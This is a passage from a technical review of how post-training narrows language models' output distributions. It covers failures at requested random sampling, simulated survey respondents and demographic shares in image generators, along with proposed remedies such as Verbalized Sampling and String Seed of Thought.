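| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column but were still easy to exploit. The program found the larger base model in 24.5% of hide-and-seek rounds, compared with an expected rate of about 14% for a perfectly random player. It found the smaller Tulu-Full in 77.6%.

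People compared four-line poems by the larger base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full for originality, pleasantness and overall preference, with five poems per model on each of four topics. The base model had the top poem for originality on all four topics, for pleasantness on none and for preference on one. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would tend to reward pleasant poems over original ones. Four topics is a small sample, and counting only the top poem favors a model whose poems vary widely. The base model's median poem ranked only about tenth of 15 for preference.

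Among the ten models, those with higher scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard benchmarks, tended to do worse on the random-number tasks and games. This is weak evidence for a general trade-off because all ten models descend from two base models of the same family, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between base models and assistants.

### Measurements at each stage

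Jang, Kim and Lee, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how far models' samples deviate from distributions stated in the prompt. They used five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice among five numbers, and two uneven distributions over five options. They drew 200 samples per target from each model and averaged the total variation distances. With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would have an average distance of about 0.04.

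| Model | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 after supervised training | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 after preference training | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2 after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 after further pretraining on code | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 assistant | 0.540 |

The distance from the targets grew at every stage of OLMo-2's post-training. More training alone doesn't explain this, because the code version of Qwen2.5 was trained on trillions more tokens and came slightly closer to the targets. But each OLMo-2 stage builds on the previous one, so the figures don't show what preference training or reinforcement learning would have done if applied directly to the base model.

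Base models also miss some targets badly. On both uneven five-option distributions, the Llama, Mistral and Qwen base models had distances between 0.30 and 0.37. Post-training improved Llama's result on the 70/30 choice, where the assistant had a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

The base models and the assistants received different prompts, which complicates the comparison. Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so they first saw three example questions with answers, while the assistants received only the request in their usual chat format. That format could itself affect the results. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers in chat templates make a model's answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

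In another experiment, Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same prompt with examples. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's weights, multiplied the difference by a factor, and added the result to the base model's weights. If post-training had moved one weight from 0.8 to 1.2, a factor of 0.25 would set it to 0.9 and a factor of 1.25 would set it to 1.3.

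| Fraction of the weight change | OLMo-2, supervised training only | Qwen2.5, full post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The distance from the targets rises almost steadily with the fraction and keeps rising past the released model. Over the same range, the average probability of Qwen2.5's most likely answer rises from 0.59 to 0.95. The weight change therefore harms sampling even when the prompt stays the same. The prompt seems to matter too, since the gap between Qwen2.5's base model and assistant was about a quarter smaller here than in the original comparison.

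All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

### Valid answers that disappear

Many requests name no distribution but have many valid answers. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote 22 such tasks with answers that a program could check. They drew 100 outputs per task at temperature 1 from the base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted the different valid answers.

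| Prompt | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid, so the assistants produced more different valid answers despite repeating themselves. The Gemma and Qwen assistants averaged only five or six different valid answers in 100 attempts. When the prompt included examples showing the form an answer should take, the base models produced about twice as many different valid answers as the assistants.

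Sorensen and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with known distributions, including people's answers to questions and draws from an urn. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the assistants. The paper describes the assistants as worse on every task, but in one of its 21 comparisons, the Llama assistant matched the urn distribution more closely than its base model did.

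Post-training's effect on calibration in the older sense also varied by model family, because post-training recipes differ. When predicting individual people's multiple-choice answers, the Gemma and Qwen assistants were less well calibrated than their base models on all five datasets, much as GPT-4 had been on exam questions. The Llama assistant was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five.

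### How small rewards become large differences

Reward training scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to raise its average score. Many versions also charge a penalty for leaving the starting model, equal to a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. Let p₀(a) be the old probability of an answer a, p(a) the new probability and r(a) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

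the sum over all answers of p(a) × [r(a) − β ln(p(a)/p₀(a))].

At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't change this total. That is possible only if r(a) − β ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) is the same for every answer. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers, and one gets 0.1 more reward than the other. With β = 0.05, the higher-reward answer becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so their probabilities become 88% and 12%.

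| β | Higher-scoring answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A reward gap of 0.1 might reflect a slight preference for one character name over another, or an error in the scoring.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that started with some probability keeps some. The penalty prevents collapse only in this narrow sense, since with β = 0.01 the less favoured answer would turn up about once in 22,000 samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Without the penalty, the optimum gives no probability to any answer below the top score,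 however small the difference.

Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If two answers earn the same reward, the factor e^(r/β) is the same for both, so they keep the ratio they had in the base model. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time, by an unusual one 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. After training that removed all the errors, it would use the common method 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that under common settings, including weak KL penalties and equal rewards, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated. Better optimisation would not fix this, because it would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

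### Raters' taste for familiar text

The rewards may themselves favour probable answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call the resulting preference typicality bias and model the reward as

r(a) = quality(a) + α ln p₀(a),

where α measures how strongly raters favour text that the base model finds probable. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

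p(a) ∝ p₀(a)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(a)/β).

If α is positive, training raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as the whole-passage rescaling that Braverman and colleagues proposed to keep long texts stable. Suppose two character names suit a story equally well, and the base model uses one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the power is 5 and the split becomes 88% to 12%, even though no rater preferred either name.

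To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each response's average log probability per token under two large base models. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 and 0.65 (standard error about 0.07 for each). In four other preference datasets, the favoured response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

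This is good evidence that ratings and probability are correlated, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and more probable. The tests on the other four datasets didn't control for correctness, and one of them used judgements from GPT-4 rather than people.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates use the average log probability per token while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole response. With β = 0.05, the power would then be about 1.1, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 12.4.

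Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that preferences are only part of the cause. They had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models write poems and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised training and 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the drop came before preference training.

### Narrow examples

Supervised training, like pretraining, rewards a model for matching frequencies, but now the frequencies are those in the worked examples. If the answer is 7 in every example that asks for a random number, a model that matches the examples perfectly will always answer 7.

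The Mistral assistant that Jang and colleagues tested fits this explanation. Its developer describes its post-training as supervised, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its average distance from the stated targets was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a supervised version of Mistral was still fairly well calibrated, but they tested whether its confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions. A model can be well calibrated in that sense and still produce heads and tails at the wrong rates when asked to simulate coin flips.

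*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces how training examples affected output diversity in Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The Think version, which reasons before answering, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after supervised training and was trained on a broader mixture. Several RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised or preference training.

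| Version | Change after supervised training | Change from preference training | Change from reinforcement learning | Share of base model's variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Training on the broader mixture restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think examples had removed, so the same method can narrow or widen a model's output depending on the data. Preference training then removed much of the variety that Instruct had regained, while Think had little left to remove. Suppressing the Think models' written reasoning made them less accurate without restoring variety, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights rather than a result of writing out reasoning before answering.

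The RL-Zero result is compatible with the reward formula, even though these models trained without any penalty for leaving the base model. The formula describes the end point of training, and they stopped well short of it. They solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Their rewards for correctness also did not favor one correct answer over another.

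### When there is one right answer

When a question has a single right answer, training is meant to concentrate the distribution on it. The target distribution for 17 + 38 gives 55 a probability of 1, so any other answer is an error. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model answered nearly all GSM8K problems correctly at least once in 16 samples, but got only 56% right on the first attempt. Post-training made the model reliable at solving problems it could already solve sometimes, and much of the variety it lost was mistakes.

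Sorensen and colleagues found a similar difference between types of task. On tasks where a model must adapt to examples in its prompt, such as a particular person's opinions, the assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, they were more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two.

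Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only the correct outputs, to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, correct programs accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety, so almost all of the loss came from removing wrong programs. Correct outputs accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions about its form. On these tasks, the model had also lost many different correct responses.

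Variety can help even when only one answer is correct. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points, because its correct answers matched while its errors differed from one another. The same method raised Think's score by 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, it lowered every model's score, because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

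## Simulated survey respondents and people in generated images

Researchers use generative models as stand-ins for human populations when they ask for a thousand voters' opinions or a thousand pictures of engineers. The target distribution is then how often each answer or trait occurs in the real population. Surveys and labour statistics record this, so researchers can compare a model's frequencies with them.

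### One persona for each respondent

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced a method they called silicon sampling. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a large US survey, and turned each person's data into a short first-person description, or persona, with traits such as race, age, ideology and party. They then added an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete it with each candidate's name.

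Using real respondents corrects for the fact that some people write more of the internet than others. A candidate's share of the vote is

the sum over all descriptions of (share of voters who fit the description) × (share of those voters who choose the candidate).

The survey provides each group's share of the population, and the model estimates how each group answers. Suppose half of all voters are young, but young people write 80% of the training text. If 30% of young voters and 60% of older ones choose the Republican, the true share is 45%. A model that reproduced the text's mix of writers would give 36%. Using equal numbers of young and old personas brings the figure back to 45%, as long as the model has the right share within each group.

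| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. For individual respondents, GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the candidate they chose 85% to 89% of the time. But the personas included each person's party, which makes most votes easy to predict. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents, not far above chance.

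Later work questioned how much the personas contribute. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that the match between simulated and human data varied with how researchers set up the simulation. Its benchmark was how well one half of the human data predicted correlations in the other half. The set-ups that most often beat this benchmark used little or no demographic information, contrary to the method's premise.

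### The OpinionQA benchmark

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison from votes to opinions. They built OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. For each question, they took the model's probabilities for the answer letters, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

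Total variation distance treats all wrong answers alike, which is a drawback for scales that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance W, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. With N options, the score is

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1).

If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always gives the next option scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

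All 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the US population than any of the nine models did. Models trained on human feedback tended to do worse than base models. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups, and it put approval of Joe Biden at over 99%. Asking models to answer as members of a group usually helped, but only modestly.

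A model can get a good alignment score by spreading out its answers, even if they don't depend on the question. Suppose people's answers to a four-point question split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 0.67, while one that gave all four answers equally often, whatever the question, would score 0.83. This may be why ada, one of OpenAI's small base models, had the highest score for all five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal.

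### The same answer 200 times

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee argue that persona surveys rest on the false assumption that each reply is a random draw from the answers a person fitting the persona might give. They first tested this without personas. In 200 separate requests at temperature 1, they asked GPT-4o to choose A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance. It chose A every time, and B every time when they swapped the percentages.

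GPT-4o's output therefore depended only on which answer was supposed to be more likely. Another request called for equal chances of 1 and 5, and no chance of 2, 3 or 4. The model always answered 1, so it avoided the middle numbers but did not split its answers evenly between 1 and 5.

When asked for a 70/30 split between A and B, GPT-4o gave A a probability about 2.5 million times that of B. Without any percentages in the prompt, the ratio was about 670, so asking for a 30% chance of B made B less likely. The natural logarithm of the first ratio is 14.75, while that of a 70/30 split is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Sampling at temperature T divides the log ratio by T, so getting the requested split would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17, which is above OpenAI's limit of 2.

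Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for random values. It chose 7 from the numbers 1 to 10 in 97% of requests, G from the alphabet in 47%, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, it only gave values from 0.27 to 0.76. When the prompt ruled out 42, its most frequent choice from 1 to 100, the model chose 37 just over half the time.

Five other assistants had favourites too, although the strength of the preference varied widely.

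| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of requests | Most common answer to the 70/30 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 99% |

GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the requested 70/30 split and used 59 of the 100 numbers, so not every model collapses completely onto one answer. It still missed other targets by wide margins, including one with most of the probability at the two ends of a five-point scale.

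### Sampling versus describing

The researchers then compared ten ways of prompting GPT-4o on five targets, including a fair coin and the 70/30 choice. Eight prompts asked for one outcome per request. The other two asked for the whole distribution at once, either as a list of 20 outcomes or as a probability for each option.

| Prompt | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
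| Report of the model's earlier errors | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Report of errors by "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Written-out sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| List of 20 outcomes | 0.03 |
| Probability for each option | 0.03 |

The sampling algorithm failed because GPT-4o's random numbers didn't cover the full range. The prompt told the model to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick the outcome. For the 70/30 choice, a number below 0.7 means A. Across 200 attempts, the model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so following the rule correctly gave A every time. On two of the five targets, the model's answer also usually didn't match the number it had written.

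The lists had the right totals, but the 20 items in each weren't random draws. Their order was almost the same from one list to the next, and the fair-coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. When each list had one item, the original failure returned.

These results alone don't show that GPT-4o knows a distribution it can't sample from. The prompt stated every target, so GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split just by repeating the numbers. Survey questions are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

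### Personas against a direct estimate

For that test, Jang and colleagues used 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, one request per persona, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a separate request without personas, it estimated the share of people who would choose each answer.

| Method | Requests per question | Average distance from Pew results |
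|---|---|---|
| 100 personas | 100 | 0.46 |
| 100 personas matched to each question's respondents | 100 | 0.48 |
| 100 personas with varied prompts | 100 | 0.36 |
| Direct estimate | 1 | 0.22 |

A distance of 0.46 means nearly half of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real results. Giving the simulated respondents the traits of people who had answered the question didn't help, so a poor choice of personas can't explain the error.

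The personas' answers varied too little. The researchers asked each of five personas the same 20 questions, repeating each question 50 times. In 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, the answer never changed, and in 80, the same answer came up more than 90% of the time.

A persona's answers should vary across samples because six traits describe a group of people who disagree with one another, even though many individuals would repeat themselves if asked twice. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a policy. If every persona gives its party's most common answer, simulated support is 100% instead of 65%. Checking only the total can miss this kind of distortion. If the shares were 70% and 30%, the simulated total would be correct at 50%, but the gap between the parties would be 100 points instead of 40.

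Direct estimates were still better than personas where GPT-4o's knowledge was poor. On the 25 questions where its estimates were worst, they were an average distance of 0.34 from the Pew results, against 0.49 for the personas. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also did better with direct estimates. But a distance of 0.22 still puts 22 of every 100 people in the wrong category. Pew publishes its results, so the models may have seen some of them in training. For a new question, nobody can check an estimate without running a survey.

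### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona, for example when the personas later talk to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, which randomly assigns each request one of 36 combinations of answer order (four options), question wording (three) and persona position (three). The persona's traits stay the same, and the number of requests doesn't increase. The method reduced the distance from the Pew results by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36.

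In a trial on 13 questions, changing only the order gave 60% of the improvement, and changing both order and wording gave 99%. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases gave 13%. The method helped most on questions where it made a persona's answers vary most.

Almost any extra variety would improve answers that barely vary, so the reduction alone doesn't prove that the new answers are realistic. Party differences are better evidence. Among 25 questions with enough data, simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the same direction as real ones on 76%, up from 64%. If the added variety were random noise, it should have blurred these differences. The improvement is still limited, though. Copies of a persona disagree because they saw the options in different orders, which is an odd source of variation, since real people with the same six traits disagree because of their different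 lives. Jang and colleagues don't settle why the order changes the answer.

### Correcting estimates with survey data

A small amount of real data can also improve simulated opinions. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) collected 15 models' estimates of how answers would be distributed on 92 questions from three surveys. They then trained regressions to convert the models' percentages into human ones. If a model gives an answer 60% and only 25% of people choose it, the pair (60, 25) is one training example. For new questions, they use the regression to convert each percentage, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

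The correction improved the alignment score in 95% of the settings, by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One to ten example distributions were often sufficient. When the models stated percentages directly instead of giving one answer at a time, the gain was much smaller, about five points for the leading model in each family. Adding demographic traits to the prompt didn't help consistently.

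The correction may work largely by flattening overconfident estimates. The regression uses the size of each percentage but not which answer it belongs to, so it can't account for people favouring, say, the middle option. For the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for the leading models without personas are exactly 80.3. We would expect this if the regression's output no longer depended on the models' estimates and was the same distribution, perhaps an even split, for every question with the same number of options.

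Flattening would also explain why alignment fell for some groups. On the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of attitudes to science and health, average alignment rose from 70 to 81 for Central Africa but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand, where the original estimates were already good. A developer who needs accurate figures for a particular group would have to check that group separately.

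### Training images and apparent amplification

Image generators raise the same problem when a prompt names a job without saying who does it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model, with the captioned web images in its training data. They covered 62 occupations and measured amplification as

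|% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|.

Women made up 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, which gives an amplification of 40 − 25 = 15 points. The model seemed to have exaggerated the imbalance in its training data.

But some training captions mentioned gender, and the prompts didn't. People often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender in 68% of training images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. Images generated from the prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" should therefore be compared with the second group, which they matched.

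| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is partly to be expected, because many of those captions specify the person's gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text, though some remained unexplained. The finding also concerns only how well the images match the training data, and a generator that matched its data could still misrepresent the workforce.

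### Recent generators and the workforce

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures for 20 occupations. The share of women across these occupations averages about 50% in the workforce but was 24% in the images. Women are 48% of scientists but appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the version. The share of men in the images was 77% in the oldest version, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in SD 3 Medium, the newest.

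Prompt wording also affects how often men appear. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, gave Midjourney two prompts for each of 67 occupations. It drew a man in 82% of images when the prompt named the job, such as "doctor", and in 66% when it described the work, such as helping people in hospital. With one image per prompt, the study can measure the overall share of men but not the share for any particular job.

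Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial generators on 75 jobs, again with one image per job. The table gives the percentage of men for some of these generators. The last two columns give each row's average distance, in percentage points, from the workforce figures and from an even split.

| Source | Male-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Gap from workforce | Gap from 50% |
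|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 50 | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| All 13 generators | 93 | 68 | 23 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT Image 1 | 96 | 88 | 16 | 18 | 39 |
| Imagen 4 | 96 | 44 | 16 | 7 | 29 |
| Nova Canvas | 64 | 44 | 38 | 14 | 11 |

In the combined figures, men make up a larger share of the images than of the workforce in all three groups of jobs. Contreras concludes that generators amplify stereotypes in both directions, but this looks more like a general lean towards men, although the difference for female-dominated jobs is small enough to be chance. Each generator's percentages are rough because they are based on about 25 images per group.

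### Which frequencies should images match?

The choice of target changes which generator looks best. Imagen 4 is closer to the workforce than Nova Canvas, but Contreras scored fairness by closeness to an even split, which put Nova Canvas first. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) also used a 1:1 ratio as its target, with 50 images for each of 30 professions. By that standard, a generator that matched the US nursing workforce, which is 87% women, would count as biased.

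The best argument for matching real-world shares is accuracy. Someone who sees many generated pictures of a profession should come away with a correct idea of who works in it, and a synthetic population for testing a product needs the right mix of people. But it is hard to choose which population to match. Gupta and Brown used 46% women for "cleaner", which combines janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Their figure for scientists combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%). The right share also depends on the country and year, which most prompts don't include.

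A model learns to reproduce the shares in its training data, so comparing its output with those shares separates errors the model introduced from imbalances it inherited. Seshadri and colleagues note that a comparison with real-world figures answers a different question. Training-data shares are useful for finding a fault, but they are a poor goal for a finished product because web images reflect whom people photograph and what they write in captions.

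The case for equal shares of men and women starts with the prompt, which doesn't specify a gender. Most users want one picture, and one picture can't show a workforce's proportions. A generator that matched the US figures would still draw a man for about five in six requests for an engineer. Across millions of images, this could reinforce the idea that engineering is a job for men, even though each picture is plausible. The drawback of equal shares is that a large collection of images would misinform people about the profession as it is now.

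An image generator cannot fully match both equal shares of demographic groups and their real shares of the workforce unless the workforce is evenly split. In *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore score generators separately on equal shares, which they call the "should-be" world, and real shares, which they call the "as-is" world. Opinion surveys pose a similar choice. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that exactly matches the US population's views may be undesirable, because it would also reproduce the population's prejudices.

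In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users shared pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Variety is a defensible default for "a doctor", but a request for German soldiers in 1943 is for a specific population, and showing racial groups in equal shares contradicts it.

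## Methods for making a model follow a stated distribution

To make a model's samples follow a target distribution, researchers have tried changing how a program samples from the model's probabilities, rewording the request, and training the model further. A simpler option is to let an ordinary random number generator make the choice.

### Sampling settings

Raising the temperature can vary the output of a model that keeps giving the same answer, but each target distribution would need its own setting. GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce the 70/30 split in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Temperature also never changes the ranking of the options, so if a model prefers tails, no temperature will make heads more common than tails.

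A high temperature also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off in 14 models. As a made-up example, suppose a model has to write a random digit. The ten digits are its ten most probable tokens, and each token, digit or not, is 37% less probable than the one ranked above it. Then 99% of the outputs are digits, but the most likely digit makes up 37% of them and the least likely 0.6%. If a higher temperature reduces the drop between neighbouring tokens to 10%, the most likely digit falls to 15% of the digits, but 35% of the outputs are no longer digits.

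The loss of variety compounds over several steps. At the original temperature, each digit has the same entropy as an even choice among 5.6 options, so a four-digit string has the same entropy as an even choice among about 1,000 of the 10,000 possible strings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, for distributions of this shape, keeping nearly all outputs valid makes variety shrink exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice.

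Top-k, top-p and min-p sampling can remove nonsensical tokens after a higher temperature has flattened the distribution, but they work well only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. To test this, the researchers took candidates for the next token in open-ended tasks such as stories, let the model finish the text from each one, and had another model judge the result. They found valid tokens far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones. A strict cutoff therefore discards valid tokens, while a loose one lets in invalid ones. If a strict cutoff discards 20% of the valid tokens at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the valid texts remain possible. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

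Results were more encouraging when researchers requested a random US state and told the sampling program how many tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. Keeping that many of the top tokens and adjusting the temperature produced only valid states, all equally often. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the usual cutoff rules had failed because they didn't cut the ranking where the valid tokens ended. But anyone who can count the valid tokens at every step probably has a list of the states, and a program could pick from that list directly.

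### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for mode collapse. It changes only the prompt. The user asks the model to write five responses, sampled at random from the full distribution, and to give a probability for each. In another version, the user asks only for unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10, and lowering this limit increases variety.

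The idea is that a collapsed model returns its most likely output for any prompt, but the prompt determines what kind of output that is. A request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities produces the most typical list, which can contain five different jokes. When a user needs only one answer, an ordinary program can draw it from the list using the stated probabilities, as in the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

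In creative writing, the method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and more capable models gained more. Zhang and colleagues also checked frequencies by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Averaged over ten trials, the stated probabilities had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. That is fairly close, although it allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.24. Because some states appear in text much more often than others, matching those frequencies wouldn't satisfy a user who wanted every state equally often.

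Asking for probabilities may add little when the aim is only variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Moving the instructions out of the system prompt raised Verbalized Sampling's coverage to 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was only three percentage points higher with the plain request than with the original prompt.

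For open-ended writing, it is also unclear what the probabilities mean, since five stories are a tiny fraction of all possible stories. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for many more in one reply lowers their quality. A large collection therefore takes many requests, and the lists from separate requests may resemble one another. If the user keeps only one response out of five, the model writes about five times as much text as necessary.

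### Computing a choice from a random string

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to write a random string first and then use it to make the choice. The model decides how to do the calculation, and usually adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes a remainder. Suppose the string is "k7Q" and the target is 70% heads. The standard codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean heads and 7 to 9 mean tails, the answer is heads.

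Adding the codes works because the biases of individual characters largely cancel. Suppose each character's code is odd 60% of the time, independently of the others. A coin flip based on one character would be off by ten percentage points, but the sum of three characters is odd 50.4% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove that, for independent characters that are not too heavily biased, the error shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer. They prove a similar result for characters that depend on earlier ones, using a more elaborate calculation.

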